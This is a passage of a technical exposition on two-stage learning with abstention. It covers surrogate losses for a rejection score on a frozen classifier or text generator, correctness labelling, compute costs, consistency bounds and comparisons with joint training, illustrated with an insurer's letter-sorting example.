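This is positive when I(e) is below 2βc/α. Since I(e) increases with e, the score changes sign at exactly one value of e, provided that there is a change at all. To put that value at e = c, the constants must satisfy

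2βc/α = c · exp(α/2) + (1 − c) · exp(−α/2)

Mohri and colleagues used α = 4 for the rewriting task. With c = 0.07, the right-hand side is 0.07 × 7.389 + 0.93 × 0.135, or about 0.643, so β is 4 × 0.643/(2 × 0.07), or about 18.4.

A wrong β silently changes the abstention cost. With β = 10, the best score would change sign at e = 0.03 instead of 0.07, so the system would withhold many outputs that are worth giving. With β = 2, the best score would be negative even for inputs where the generator never errs, so the system would withhold everything. β also has to be recalculated for each c. For α = 4, the correct value falls from 28.0 at c = 0.02 to 16.3 at c = 0.15.

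With the correct β of 18.4, the best scores all lie between about −0.12 (always wrong) and +0.08 (always right). These scores fit within the range of r that Mohri and colleagues used. They fine-tuned a language model to judge each rewrite with "yes" or "no" and subtracted 0.5 from the probability of "yes", so r could only lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The small scores don't mean low confidence, and they can't be compared with scores from the other loss.

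The ICLR 2024 version is the better one to implement from, because the first preprint by Mohri and colleagues has an error in one definition of the abstention loss. The condition is written as a ≠ −1 instead of a = −1, which would penalise correct outputs. The loss of Mao and colleagues also works with these correctness labels and is simpler to set up, since it doesn't require choosing α or calculating β.

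### Collecting correctness labels

For an ordinary classifier, a program can produce the correctness labels by comparing h(x) with y once the true classes are known. Labelling a text generator's outputs usually requires human judgement, and the labels depend on what counts as right. Mohri and colleagues labelled 2,000 rewrites, some of which took several minutes to judge. They marked 1,019 as right, 220 as wrong, and 761 as relying on information found only in the page's title.

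They counted that last group as right, since a Wikipedia title is usually a good guide to what a paragraph is about. This gave an error rate of 11%, while counting the group as wrong would have given 49%, and training would have given the abstention score a very different rule. They point out that such rewrites are less likely to be factual in a novel, where a paragraph may have little to do with the title.

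The labels should come from inputs the classifier did not train on. Suppose the insurer's classifier has nearly memorised its training letters and gets only 0.1% of them wrong, compared with 5% of new letters. Ten thousand training letters would include 10 errors, while the same number of new letters would include 500. The best constant score would be ½ · ln(0.05/0.001), or +1.96, and with the trained score the classifier would answer nearly every letter. The classifier is also likely to be more confident on letters it has memorised, so a score that uses this confidence would be trained on values that new letters rarely produce.

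For their image tests, Mohri and colleagues trained the classifier on half of the 60,000 training images and the abstention score on the other half. The score therefore learns from the classifier's mistakes on images it wasn't trained on, but the classifier has less training data. Someone who already has a trained classifier can avoid this trade-off by collecting new cases or using part of the original test set. Some of those cases have to be kept aside to measure how well the score works, since the cases used to fit it can't be used for that.

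*WisdomNet* (2026) trains a network, relabels the training samples that the network misclassifies as a new "reject" class, and then trains it further with that class added. The further training changes the classifier, so the method can't be used when the classifier has to stay frozen. In a two-dimensional example, the first network was about 98% accurate, and the final one made no errors while rejecting about 5% of the points. That network has only four hidden units, so it can't memorise much, and its training errors are informative. A large network might make almost no training errors, leaving few samples to relabel.

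### How few errors a strong classifier supplies

The number of errors limits what the second stage can learn, and a better classifier makes fewer of them. A text generator with 89% accuracy, like the one above, makes 200 errors in about 1,800 labelled cases. Getting 200 errors takes 20,000 cases at 99% accuracy and 200,000 at 99.9%. Image experiments can make collecting enough errors look easier than it is. The classifier that Mohri and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST was only 85.3% accurate, so the 30,000 images set aside for the score would have supplied roughly 4,400 errors.

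The abstention decisions that affect the loss most are usually the easiest to learn, because they concern groups whose error rate is far from c. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 labelled letters instead of 10,000. About 50 of them open with a policy number, and the classifier gets 48 or 49 of those wrong, when only 2.5 errors would be tolerable at c = 0.05. Chance variation in the sample could not plausibly hide a gap that large. The 250 typed letters should contain about 10 errors, against a limit of 12.5. There is about a one in five chance that the sample contains 13 or more, in which case the score would withhold all typed letters. But this would raise the loss by only 0.01 per typed letter, because their conditional error is so close to c. A small group with a high error rate is harder to learn if it hardly appears in the labelled data.

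The insurer can find more of the classifier's errors with the same number of checks by choosing which letters to label. It might check every handwritten letter but only one printed form in ten, and count each checked printed form ten times in the loss. Without this weighting, printed forms would have too little influence, and a score that can't fully separate them from handwritten letters would abstain too often.

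Some training losses instead give errors extra weight just because errors are rare. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a small network that predicts when a robot-control model is failing. Its training loss weights each failure by the ratio of non-failures to failures. This is common practice, but it changes where the score crosses zero. A logistic score trained this way is zero where the conditional error equals the average error rate, regardless of the cost of abstaining. If the insurer's classifier is wrong on 9.45% of letters, a cut-off at zero would act as if c were 0.0945 instead of 0.05. The insurer would have to move the cut-off or remove the extra weight.

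### What the abstention score reads

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes that the abstention decision can use any available information, including the input, the classifier's probabilities, its confidence, or a combination of these. The score r can distinguish two inputs only if they differ in the information it uses. If r uses only the classifier's confidence, it can't separate customers' letters from brokers' in the earlier example. If it also uses the sender type, then with c = 0.10 and the exponential Φ, the best scores are +0.80 for customers (e = 0.02) and −0.55 for brokers (e = 0.30).

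At the other extreme, r can ignore the classifier's output. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a separated rejector. It can run before the classifier, which avoids computing predictions that the system would withhold anyway. But it would have to predict the classifier's errors from the input alone, so people mostly use it to detect novel inputs.

Combining the two usually makes more sense. In their image tests, Mohri and colleagues gave r both the image and the classifier's probability for its answer, and reported that including this probability was important. For the text generator, the inputs to r were the original passage and the rewrite.

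A small model can also compute the abstention score from the classifier's hidden features, the numbers the classifier computes on the way to its answer. The classifier produces these features anyway, so using them takes little extra computation. The robot-failure network averages the features from each of two cameras and from the written instruction, which gives 6,144 numbers per time step. It then passes these through one hidden layer of 64 units to produce a failure score. The network has about 393,000 adjustable weights, which is tiny by current standards.

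*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) offers a similar range of designs for models that answer questions about images. It uses a single linear layer when the features form one list of numbers, such as the output probabilities of successive words. When they form a sequence, it can use a small two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *ViLU* (2025) trains a second model to tell a frozen model's right predictions from its wrong ones, using the frozen model's image and text representations. The second model combines the image with the candidate labels, because an error can come from a blurred picture or from two labels that mean nearly the same thing.

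The second stage can also be a large model. For the rewriting task, Mohri and colleagues fine-tuned a full-sized language model, T5X 1.1 XXL, as the abstention score. A model like this can detect differences in meaning that a linear layer might miss, but it has to run on every output, which adds considerably to the computation for each answer.

A large second stage can also memorise the correctness labels. If r can fit each labelled case separately, the exponential loss drives the score of every right answer towards infinity and the score of every wrong answer to ½ · ln(c), about −1.50 for c = 0.05. The resulting scores may be of little use on new inputs. Stopping the training early and penalising large weights both help. With only a few hundred errors, it seems wise to begin with logistic regression on the classifier's confidence and a handful of other features, and try a larger model only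 if it lowers the abstention loss on held-out cases.

### When the classifier or the cost changes

Correctness labels record whether a particular classifier's answers were right, so a new classifier needs new labels. When the insurer installs a new version, it can run that version on the stored letters, compare the answers with the known classes, and refit r. For a text generator, people have to read the new outputs to label them, which Mohri and colleagues consider one of the main drawbacks of the method. An old label remains valid if the new generator produces the same output for the same input.

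If r takes hidden features as input, it needs refitting after the classifier is retrained, even if every answer stays the same, because retraining can change what each feature represents.

Changing c requires no new labels. For an ideal exponential score, moving the cut-off is enough. For example, if c rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the system should answer when r(x) is above −½ · ln 2, about −0.35. A score from a limited family may fit best near the cost used in training, so refitting is safer. Mohri and colleagues trained a separate score for each of seven costs on the rewriting task, though they adjusted the cut-off slightly at the two extremes.

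### The computation saved

The experiments by Mao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much computation the two-stage scheme saves. They trained ResNet-34, an image network with about 21 million weights, for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Training on an image takes about three times as much computation as running the network on it, so training the classifier once takes about as much computation as running it on 200 × 50,000 × 3 = 30 million images.

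Suppose someone keeps this classifier and collects 10,000 new labelled images. Running the classifier once on each image takes 10,000 runs, and its hidden features can be stored. A second-stage network that reads the 512 features of the last layer through 64 hidden units has about 33,000 weights, so one run takes at most 1/640 of the compute of a ResNet-34 run. Training it for 200 epochs on the stored features adds at most the equivalent of 9,400 classifier runs. The total is equivalent to under 20,000 classifier runs, about 1/1,500 of the compute needed to train the classifier again.

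The saving is even greater if c is uncertain, because trying seven values of c means fitting only seven small networks on the same stored features. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that with joint training, changing how often the system abstains can mean retraining the whole model.

But the saving depends on the second stage being small. In the image tests by Mohri and colleagues, the classifier and the abstention score were both five-layer networks, each trained on half of the images, so the second stage probably took about as much computation as the first. For text, human labelling may cost more than the computation. At two minutes per rewrite, 2,000 correctness labels take about 67 hours.

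## What the consistency guarantees promise

Minimizing the surrogate loss exactly gives the same decisions as the best abstention rule for a fixed classifier. In practice, training stops somewhat above the minimum, and the score comes from a limited family of functions. Consistency theory bounds the abstention loss that these two shortfalls can cause.

The abstention loss is hard to minimise and isn't smooth, the two usual reasons that Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives for training with a surrogate. At any one input, the exponential and logistic surrogates are convex in the score, so their graph has a single valley. (If the score is a neural network, the loss isn't convex in the network's weights, and training can still get stuck.)

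Let A(r) be the average abstention loss of a score r on new inputs, and S(r) its average surrogate loss. For either loss, the excess of a score is its average loss minus the lowest average any function could reach. For A, the lowest average is the average of min(e(x), c). For S with the exponential Φ, it is the average of 2√(e(x)·c), found by substituting the best score, ½ · ln(c/e(x)), into the loss.

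### Bayes consistency

A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of scores that brings S(r) down to the lowest value any function can reach also brings A(r) down to its lowest value.

The guarantee is weak. Mao and colleagues point out that the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so we may learn nothing about A(r) from knowing that S(r) is within 1% of its minimum. Bayes consistency also applies only to the family of all functions. In a restricted family, even the exact minimiser of a Bayes-consistent loss can make the wrong decisions.

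For example, suppose that 90% of letters have one page and the rest have three, and that the classifier gets 2% of the one-page letters and 20% of the three-page letters wrong. Suppose also that r(x) must have the form a · pages. With c = 0.05, the classifier answers everything if a is positive, for an average loss of 0.038, and withholds every answer if a is negative, for a loss of 0.05. Answering is better, but the exponential surrogate is lowest at a = −0.065, so after training the classifier would withhold every answer. The three-page letters have too much influence on a because their scores are three times as large. Adding a constant, so that r(x) = a · pages + b, would solve the problem. The classifier could then answer the one-page letters and withhold its answers on the three-page letters, for a loss of 0.023.

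Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, cite a 2013 result by Long and Servedio. In some cases, minimising a Bayes-consistent loss leaves the error rate stuck at a constant, while minimising an inconsistent loss brings it towards zero.

### Consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

A consistency bound applies to a particular family of functions F, and to scores that fall short of the minimum. It has the form

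A(r) − A\*(F) + M_A(F) ≤ Γ(S(r) − S\*(F) + M_S(F))

for every score r in F and every distribution of the data. Here A\*(F) and S\*(F) are the lowest averages that any single member of the family reaches, and Γ is a function that never decreases. In useful bounds, Γ(t) shrinks to zero as t does, so a small surrogate excess forces a small abstention excess. The literature calls this an H-consistency bound, after the usual symbol for the family.

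The two M terms are *minimizability gaps*. For the surrogate loss,

M_S(F) = S\*(F) − the average over x of the lowest surrogate loss that any member of F can reach at x

The gap is the extra average loss from having to use one function for all inputs. In the example with pages, the best value of a is different for one-page and three-page letters. If each kind could use its own best value, the average surrogate loss would be 0.077. The best single value of a gives 0.087, so the gap is about 0.010. For the abstention loss, the gap is 0.038 − 0.023 = 0.015.

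Training can bring S(r) down to S\*(F), but it can't reduce the gap, which depends only on the family, the loss and the data. Mohri and colleagues describe it as something we can't hope to estimate or minimise. When the surrogate gap is large, the bound allows a large abstention loss even after perfect training.

The minimizability gap is zero for the family of all functions, and also whenever the family contains the best possible score. It is never larger than the approximation error, which is how far the best member of the family falls short of the best of all functions, and it can be smaller. For example, the family of all functions with values between −0.5 and 0.5 has a positive approximation error, because the best exponential score for letters that open with a policy number is −1.48, outside that range. Its minimizability gap is still zero, because the family contains a function that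 takes the best available value at each input.

### A proof for the exponential loss

The bound is easy to prove for the exponential Φ and the family of all functions. Consider one input, with conditional error e.

First, suppose that r has the wrong sign, so the system answers when it should withhold or the reverse. The expected surrogate loss is e · exp(r) + c · exp(−r), which has a single valley on the other side of zero. On the wrong side, the loss can't go below its value at r = 0, which is e + c. The lowest value anywhere is 2√(ec), so the surrogate excess is at least

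e + c − 2√(ec) = (√e − √c)²

Next, compare this with the abstention loss. Answering costs e and withholding costs c, so a wrong decision has an excess of

|e − c| = |√e − √c| · (√e + √c)

The first factor is at most the square root of the surrogate excess. The second is at most √(2(e + c)), because (√e + √c)² is never more than 2(e + c). Since e is at most 1, this gives

abstention excess at x ≤ √(2(1 + c) · surrogate excess at x)

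If r has the right sign, the abstention excess is zero and the inequality holds anyway.

Finally, average over all inputs. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

excess of A(r) ≤ √(2(1 + c) · excess of S(r))

With c = 0.05 and a surrogate excess of 0.001, the abstention excess is at most √0.0021, or about 0.046. But a system that always withholds needs no training, and its excess is at most 0.05 because its average loss is 0.05. Guaranteeing an abstention excess of at most 0.005, or 20 cents a letter for the insurer, would require a surrogate excess below 0.000012.

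The bound is tighter if the classifier is accurate. We can replace 1 + c with the classifier's average error rate plus c by keeping e + c in the formula until the averaging step and then using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the insurer, the new term is 0.0945 + 0.05, and the bound falls from 0.046 to 0.017.

Even that is pessimistic for the insurer's four kinds of letter. For each kind, the table gives the effect of deciding wrongly on every letter of that kind, weighted by its share of all letters.

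| Kind of letter | e(x) | Least increase in S(r) | Increase in A(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed form | 0.01 | 0.0092 | 0.0240 |
| Typed letter | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Handwritten letter | 0.30 | 0.0105 | 0.0250 |
| Opens with policy number | 0.97 | 0.0290 | 0.0460 |

If all letters of the same kind get the same score, a surrogate excess of 0.001 means that only decisions about typed letters can be wrong. The abstention excess is then at most 0.0025, or 10 cents a letter. A general bound must be much looser because it also covers data in which many inputs have a conditional error close to c, where a wrong decision barely raises the surrogate loss.

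The insurer doesn't know the conditional errors e(x), so it can't do this calculation or find its surrogate excess. It can estimate S(r) from labelled letters, but the lowest possible value of S(r) depends on e(x).

Mohri and colleagues prove a similar bound for their loss with a fixed text generator, again for the family of all functions. The bound requires α and β to be related so that the sign changes at e = c. With α = 4 and c = 0.07, it is about 0.71 times the square root of the surrogate excess, or 0.022 for an excess of 0.001. This doesn't make their loss better, because the two surrogates have different scales. At e = c = 0.07, the lowest expected surrogate loss is 0.71 for theirs and 0.14 for the other, so an excess of 0.001 is a much smaller fraction of the lowest loss for theirs.

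### Why the square root is hard to avoid

Because of the square root, reducing the surrogate excess by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10. Switching to another smooth loss doesn't help. In their paper on growth rates, Mao and colleagues prove that, for ordinary two-class problems, the best possible Γ behaves like a square root near zero for every convex loss that meets mild smoothness conditions, including the exponential and logistic losses.

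Piecewise linear losses can give tighter guarantees. The best known is the hinge loss, Φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t). In the second stage, its expected value is e + c at r = 0 and has a minimum of 2 · min(e, c). The surrogate excess of a wrong decision is therefore at least |e − c|, which is also its abstention excess. A surrogate excess of 0.001 guarantees an abstention excess of at most 0.001.

But the best hinge score is +1 or −1, depending on whether e is below or above c. It doesn't show how far e is from c, so if the insurer's costs changed, it would have to refit the score instead of moving the cut-off. Smooth losses are also the usual choice for training neural networks. A better Γ is only one consideration in choosing a loss, especially as the minimizability gap can also differ between losses.

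### The general second-stage theorem

Mao and colleagues extend the argument to other choices of Φ and to limited families. They assume that Φ already has a consistency bound for ordinary two-class problems, with some concave function Γ. For any fixed classifier, the second stage then satisfies

A(r) − A\*(F) + M_A(F) ≤ (1 + c) · Γ((S(r) − S\*(F) + M_S(F)) / c)

The proof turns the abstention decision at each input into an ordinary two-class problem. The expected loss puts a weight of e on answering and c on withholding. These weights don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities, but dividing both by e + c makes them so. For typed letters, with e = 0.04 and c = 0.05, the results are 0.44 and 0.56. The known bound for Φ applies to this two-class problem. Multiplying by e + c to return to the original scale gives

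abstention excess at x ≤ (e + c) · Γ(surrogate excess at x / (e + c))

Since e + c lies between c and 1 + c, replacing it with 1 + c outside Γ and with c inside Γ can only increase the right-hand side. Averaging over all inputs then gives the theorem.

Mao and colleagues omit the factor 1 + c from their theorem for the second stage alone, and Mao repeats that version in a later thesis. Their proof divides the abstention excess by e + c but leaves out the multiplication that should follow. The theorem for both stages in the same paper includes the factor.

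A simple case shows that the factor is necessary. Suppose c = 0.7, the classifier is always wrong, and the score is just above zero everywhere. The system answers everything with a loss of 1, whereas abstaining would give a loss of 0.7, so the abstention excess is 0.3. The surrogate excess is about (1 − √0.7)², or 0.027. For the exponential, Γ(t) = √(2t), so the version without the factor gives an upper bound of √(2 × 0.027/0.7), or about 0.28, which is below the actual excess of 0.3. With the factor, the bound is 0.47, so the inequality holds.

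For the exponential, the bound without the factor still holds when c is below about 0.62. Most applications use a much lower c, so omitting the factor rarely matters in practice. At c = 0.05, the factor changes the bound by only 5%.

A greater weakness is that the general form is loose. With c = 0.05 and a surrogate excess of 0.001, it gives a bound of 1.05 × √(2 × 0.001/0.05), or 0.21, compared with 0.046 from the direct proof. The general form uses the largest possible e + c outside Γ and the smallest inside, although no single input can have both values. For the exponential, this multiplies the bound by √((1 + c)/c), which is about 4.6 here and grows as c shrinks.

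The bound is 0.21, more than four times the loss from always withholding. It supports using this surrogate loss, because reducing the surrogate excess eventually produces the right decisions, but it doesn't show that a particular trained score is good.

### The theorem for both stages

The second-stage theorem compares r with the best score for the given classifier. It holds regardless of how that classifier was trained, but it can't show whether a different classifier would have been better.

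The theorem for both stages compares the classifier and score together with the best pair from their two families. Let T(h) be the classifier's average training loss, such as cross-entropy, and H the family of possible classifiers. Mao and colleagues prove that

A(h, r) − A\*(H, F) + M_A(H, F) ≤ Γ₁(T(h) − T\*(H) + M_T(H)) + (1 + c) · Γ₂((S(r) − S\*(F) + M_S(F)) / c)

Γ₁ comes from a consistency bound for the classifier's training loss, and Γ₂ from the bound for Φ. For any input, the family F must contain a function that answers and one that abstains.

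The two terms correspond to two sources of loss. Let e\* be the lowest conditional error at x among all classifiers in H. The excess over the best pair is

[loss with r − min(e, c)] + [min(e, c) − min(e\*, c)]

The first bracket is the loss from a poor abstention decision, which the second-stage argument covers. Fitting r can reduce this loss but not the second bracket, which is the loss from a poor classifier when the abstention decision is right.

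For the letters that open with a policy number, e is 0.97 and e\* could be 0.03. With c = 0.05, the second bracket is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, which averages 0.001 over all the post and corresponds to the 4 cents a letter that the flawed classifier adds. The proof replaces this bracket with e − e\*, which is 0.94 here and averages 0.047. The theorem therefore does not account for most of the benefit of abstaining, which is that a withheld answer costs the same however bad the classifier is.

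Someone who downloads a classifier instead of training it usually doesn't know how far T(h) is above its minimum, so the first term is unknown. The second-stage theorem is more relevant to them. Joint training has guarantees of the same type only for some losses.

### What a small excess leaves open

A small average excess doesn't guarantee a low selective risk. Suppose the insurer's system answers only one in five of the letters that open with a policy number and sends everything else to the clerk. Its average loss is 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.05, about 0.059, which is 0.036 above the best possible value of 0.0235. This is within the 0.046 that the direct bound allows for a surrogate excess of 0.001, but 97% of the system's answers are wrong. The clerk handles 99% of the letters, so the average loss is a poor measure of how accurate the system's few answers are. Controlling their error rate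 requires a separate guarantee.

The bounds also assume that S(r) and A(r) are averages over the same distribution of inputs and errors. If customers begin to write different kinds of letters, a low surrogate loss on the old letters guarantees nothing about the new ones.

### Realizable consistency

Mao and colleagues also prove that their scheme has *realizable consistency*. The data are realizable if the two families contain a classifier and a score whose average abstention loss is zero. A surrogate loss is realizable consistent if minimising it on such data brings the abstention loss to zero.

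With a constant positive c, every withheld answer adds to the loss, so a system has zero loss only if it answers every input correctly. The family must therefore contain an error-free classifier, which makes abstention unnecessary. A zero-loss system could abstain only if c were zero on some inputs. If c is zero everywhere, withholding every answer gives zero loss.

The proof for error-free data is simple. The first stage finds a classifier without errors, so the exponential loss in the second stage is c · exp(−r). If the family of scores is closed under scaling, meaning that it contains every multiple of each score, then multiplying a positive score by ever larger numbers brings the loss as close to zero as we like.

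A frozen classifier that makes errors, like the insurer's, doesn't satisfy the assumption. Mao and colleagues use realizable consistency to explain why two-stage training did better than joint training on images in their score-based paper, which treats abstention as an extra class with its own score. They argue that their networks were flexible enough for the experiments to come close to the realizable case. But their two-stage system's average abstention loss on CIFAR-100 was 9.54% with c = 0.15, far from zero. In their paper on growth rates, they call realizability a strong assumption that typically fails in practice. Realizable consistency may have contributed to the results, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

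### From a finite sample to a guarantee

Consistency bounds start from the surrogate loss on all future inputs, while training minimises it on a sample. Mao and colleagues bridge this difference for the jointly trained score-based loss, and note that similar results follow from their two-stage theorem. Let r̂ be the function with the lowest average surrogate loss on m independent labelled cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

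A(r̂) − A\*(F) ≤ Γ(4 · Rad + 2B · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)) + M_S(F)) − M_A(F)

B is the largest value the surrogate loss can take. Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses in the family can match random plus and minus signs on m cases. A flexible family can match them closely, so its low loss on the sample may be partly luck.

The derivation uses the standard result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average is within 2 · Rad + B · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the true average for every function in the family at once. The sample may therefore understate the surrogate loss of the function that performs best on it, and overstate the loss of the truly best function, by up to this amount each. The chosen function's surrogate loss then exceeds the best in the family by at most twice this amount, and the consistency bound converts that excess into abstention loss.

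The direct exponential bound is loose for the insurer. Suppose exponential scores can range from −1.5 to 1.5, which includes the best score for each of the four kinds of letter. Then B is about 4.5. With 10,000 correctness labels and δ = 0.05, the term with B is 0.12. Even if Rad and the gaps were zero, the bound would be √(2.1 × 0.12), or about 0.5. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 66 billion labels. The bound must hold for every possible distribution, so the score may do far better on real letters.

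The insurer can learn much more by measuring the abstention loss on labelled letters that it didn't use for training. If the system follows the best rule for the four kinds of letter, 10,000 such letters would determine its average loss to within about 0.0025, with 95% confidence. This measurement shows whether the system does better than the clerk alone, the classifier alone or a confidence threshold, but not how close the score is to the best possible one.

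## What is lost and gained by not training both together

The second-stage guarantees treat the classifier as fixed, so they don't show whether a different one would have worked better with abstention. Joint training searches for such a classifier by learning it and the abstention decision together from a single loss.

### A separate score or an extra class

Joint training can keep the abstention score r separate from the classifier h. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri introduced this form for two classes, and Mao and colleagues write the version for several classes as

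ℓ(h, x, y) · Φ(−αr(x)) + Ψ(c) · Φ(βr(x))

where ℓ is a smooth training loss such as cross-entropy, α and β are positive constants, and Ψ is an increasing function that can adjust the abstention cost. This is the second-stage loss with ℓ in place of the error indicator, which gradient descent can't use while the classifier is still changing.

The alternative is to add "abstain" as an extra class. The network then computes n + 1 scores instead of n, and abstains when the extra score is at least as high as all the others. According to Mao and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag proposed this approach in 2020, and Cao and coauthors extended it to a wider range of losses in 2022.

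The extra-class form depends on rewriting the abstention loss. If k(x) is the class with the highest score, with "abstain" included, the abstention loss equals

1[k(x) ≠ y] + (1 − c) · 1[k(x) ≠ abstain] + c − 1

This gives 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for an abstention. The constant c − 1 doesn't affect training, and the other two terms are ordinary classification errors, so an ordinary smooth loss can replace each of them. With cross-entropy, which Mozannar and Sontag used, the result is

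−ln p_y − (1 − c) · ln p_abstain

Each training letter counts once as an example of its true class and again, with weight 1 − c, as an example of "abstain". If the true class probabilities at an input are q₁, …, qₙ, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are pₖ = qₖ/(2 − c) and p_abstain = (1 − c)/(2 − c). With these probabilities, the classifier abstains when the highest qₖ is at most 1 − c, which is Chow's rule.

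The network has to be precise to follow this rule. With c = 0.05, the best probability for "abstain" is 0.487 on every input. A class with a true probability of 0.99 gets 0.508, and one with 0.90 gets 0.462.

### Why many joint losses get the cut-off wrong

The extra-class form is consistent with almost any standard loss. The form with a separate score is much harder to make consistent when there are more than two classes. In 2019, Ni and coauthors left open whether any Bayes-consistent loss of this kind existed.

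With the exponential Φ and α = β = 1, the expected joint loss at an input is E · exp(r) + Ψ(c) · exp(−r), where E is the expected value of ℓ. The best classifier minimizes E, and the best score is then ½ · ln(Ψ(c)/E). This score changes sign where E = Ψ(c), but it should change sign where the chance of error equals c. For the two points to coincide at every c, the minimum of E must depend only on the chance of error.

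With two classes, cross-entropy works if the abstention cost c is replaced with Ψ(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c), because the chance of error determines both class probabilities. For example, a cost of 0.05 becomes 0.199.

With three classes, a single cutoff Ψ(c) on expected cross-entropy can't always separate the letters the system should answer from those it shouldn't. Suppose the insurer opens a third desk, for cancellations, and sets c = 0.10. One letter has probabilities of 0.89 for a complaint, 0.11 for a claim and 0 for a cancellation. Another has 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The system should withhold its answer on the first letter, where the chance of error is 0.11, and answer the second, where it is 0.09. But the lowest expected cross-entropy is 0.347 for the first letter and 0.365 for the second, so any Ψ(c) high enough for the system to answer the second letter also makes it answer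 the first.

Mao and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. If the lowest expected value of ℓ at some input differs from βΨ(1 − highest class probability)/α, no consistency bound can guarantee that the excess abstention loss goes to zero whenever the excess surrogate loss does. This holds for all the usual model families, including linear models and neural networks.

They also found three losses that pass the test, which settled the question Ni and coauthors had raised. One is the mean absolute error, 1 − p_y. Its expected value is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most likely class, and it then equals the chance of error. The other two are a hinge loss whose scores must sum to zero and a margin loss that is the same size for every wrong answer, no matter how narrowly it is wrong.

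All three losses are awkward to train with. The hinge loss doesn't fit the softmax, and the margin loss isn't convex. With the mean absolute error, a network learns slowly when there are many classes. An untrained network with 100 classes gives the true class a probability p of about 0.01. The derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit then has magnitude p(1 − p), about 0.0099, compared with 1 − p = 0.99 for cross-entropy. The consistency bound for the mean absolute error also grows in proportion to the number of classes.

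The two-stage scheme avoids this conflict by using separate losses for classification and abstention. The classifier can be trained with cross-entropy, and the abstention score can be trained on the exact error indicator.

### An extra class on a disc

Mao and colleagues argue that the extra-class form has a weakness of its own, and illustrate it with a disc cut by two straight lines. In one version, points are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. In the left half, the two classes are mixed equally. In the right half, all the upper points are in class 1 and the lower points in class 2.

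A linear classifier can separate upper from lower, and a second linear score, r = x₁, can be used to abstain on exactly the left half. With c = 0.10, the average loss is 0.05, the lowest possible.

With an extra class, the three scores might be x₂, −x₂ and a linear function g. The system abstains where g(x) ≥ |x₂|. This region is a wedge with its point on the line between the classes, so it can't match a half-disc. For g(x) = b − x₁, the loss is lowest, at about 0.075, when b is about 0.8. The system then answers some of the mixed points and abstains on many of the clear ones.

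However, the example requires the weights of every linear function to have length 1. Without that restriction, g(x) = −20x₁ produces a wedge that nearly fills the left half, and the loss falls to 0.056. Steeper functions bring the loss as close to 0.05 as we like. A deep network can also learn curved scores, so the disc example is a poor guide to whether an extra class will work for images.

Mao and colleagues also describe a two-stage version of the extra-class form. It freezes the n class scores and learns only the extra score g, by minimising

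1[h(x) ≠ y] · Φ(g(x) − m(x)) + c · Φ(m(x) − g(x))

where m(x) is the highest class score. With r(x) = m(x) − g(x), this is exactly the second-stage loss with a separate score. The difference lies in what the model has to learn. If g is a constant, the system simply thresholds the classifier's highest logit, so the extra score needs to learn only how the threshold should vary between inputs.

### What a frozen classifier can cost

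Suppose c = 0.10, two kinds of letter are equally common, and there are only two classifiers to choose from. The even classifier is right on 85% of each kind. The specialist is right on 99% of one kind and 50% of the other.

Training for accuracy alone selects the even classifier, which is right on 85% of all letters, over the specialist, which is right on 74.5%. But the even classifier's chance of error is 0.15 on every letter, which is higher than the loss of 0.10 for abstaining, so the best abstention score for it withholds every answer, for an average loss of 0.10. Joint training could select the specialist instead, with an abstention score that withholds answers only on the half of the letters it is bad at. The average loss would then be 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.055.

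No second stage can recover this difference of 0.045, because the damage is done before it starts. (The theorem for both stages still holds. The classifier's minimizability gap isn't zero here, and it allows for a loss of this size.)

The specialist is better whenever c, the penalty for abstaining, is between 0.01 and 0.29. Its advantage is largest at c = 0.15, where its loss is 0.08 and the even classifier's is 0.15. Above 0.29, the even classifier is better because the penalty for withholding half of the letters is too large. The right choice therefore depends on c, which the people who trained the classifier may not have known.

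*When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, adapted from Bansal and coauthors, with 35 points and a linear classifier. The most accurate line gets 24 points right. To get 34 of the 35 right, the system has to pass 20 points to a person who never makes mistakes. A different line gets only 21 right on its own, but its mistakes are easier to separate from its correct answers, so the system needs to pass on only 15 to get the same total.

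### When nothing is lost

In both cases, no classifier in the family does well on all inputs, so training has to favour some inputs over others. Suppose the insurer's family also contained a classifier that was right on 99% of one kind of letter and 85% of the other. Training for accuracy would select it, and adding abstention afterwards would give a loss of 0.055, the same as joint training.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for regression, where the model predicts a number and its loss is the squared error. Their condition, *weak realizability*, is that the family contains the function that gives the average outcome for each input. That function has the lowest expected squared error at every input. An abstention rule only decides whether the system incurs that error or a fixed penalty for abstaining, so the same function is best under any rule. Training on all the data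 without regard to abstention and fitting the rule afterwards therefore approaches the lowest possible loss as the data grow.

They extend the argument to classification, where the family has to contain the Bayes classifier. Special joint losses are then unnecessary.

The condition concerns what the family of classifiers can express, so meeting it doesn't prevent losses from a badly trained classifier. The insurer's family may well contain a classifier that handles policy numbers correctly, but the frozen one learned from old letters and mishandles them, which still costs 4 cents a letter.

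Joint training can also do worse than training in two stages, even with a perfectly flexible model family. Li and colleagues prove that it can get stuck in a poor solution. In a small example, half of an insurer's claims take 5 days to settle and half take 40, and the claim form shows which is which. A model starts out predicting 5 days for all of them, so its squared error on each long claim is 35², or 1,225. If the penalty for withholding a prediction is 100, the best abstention rule for this model withholds the prediction on every long claim.

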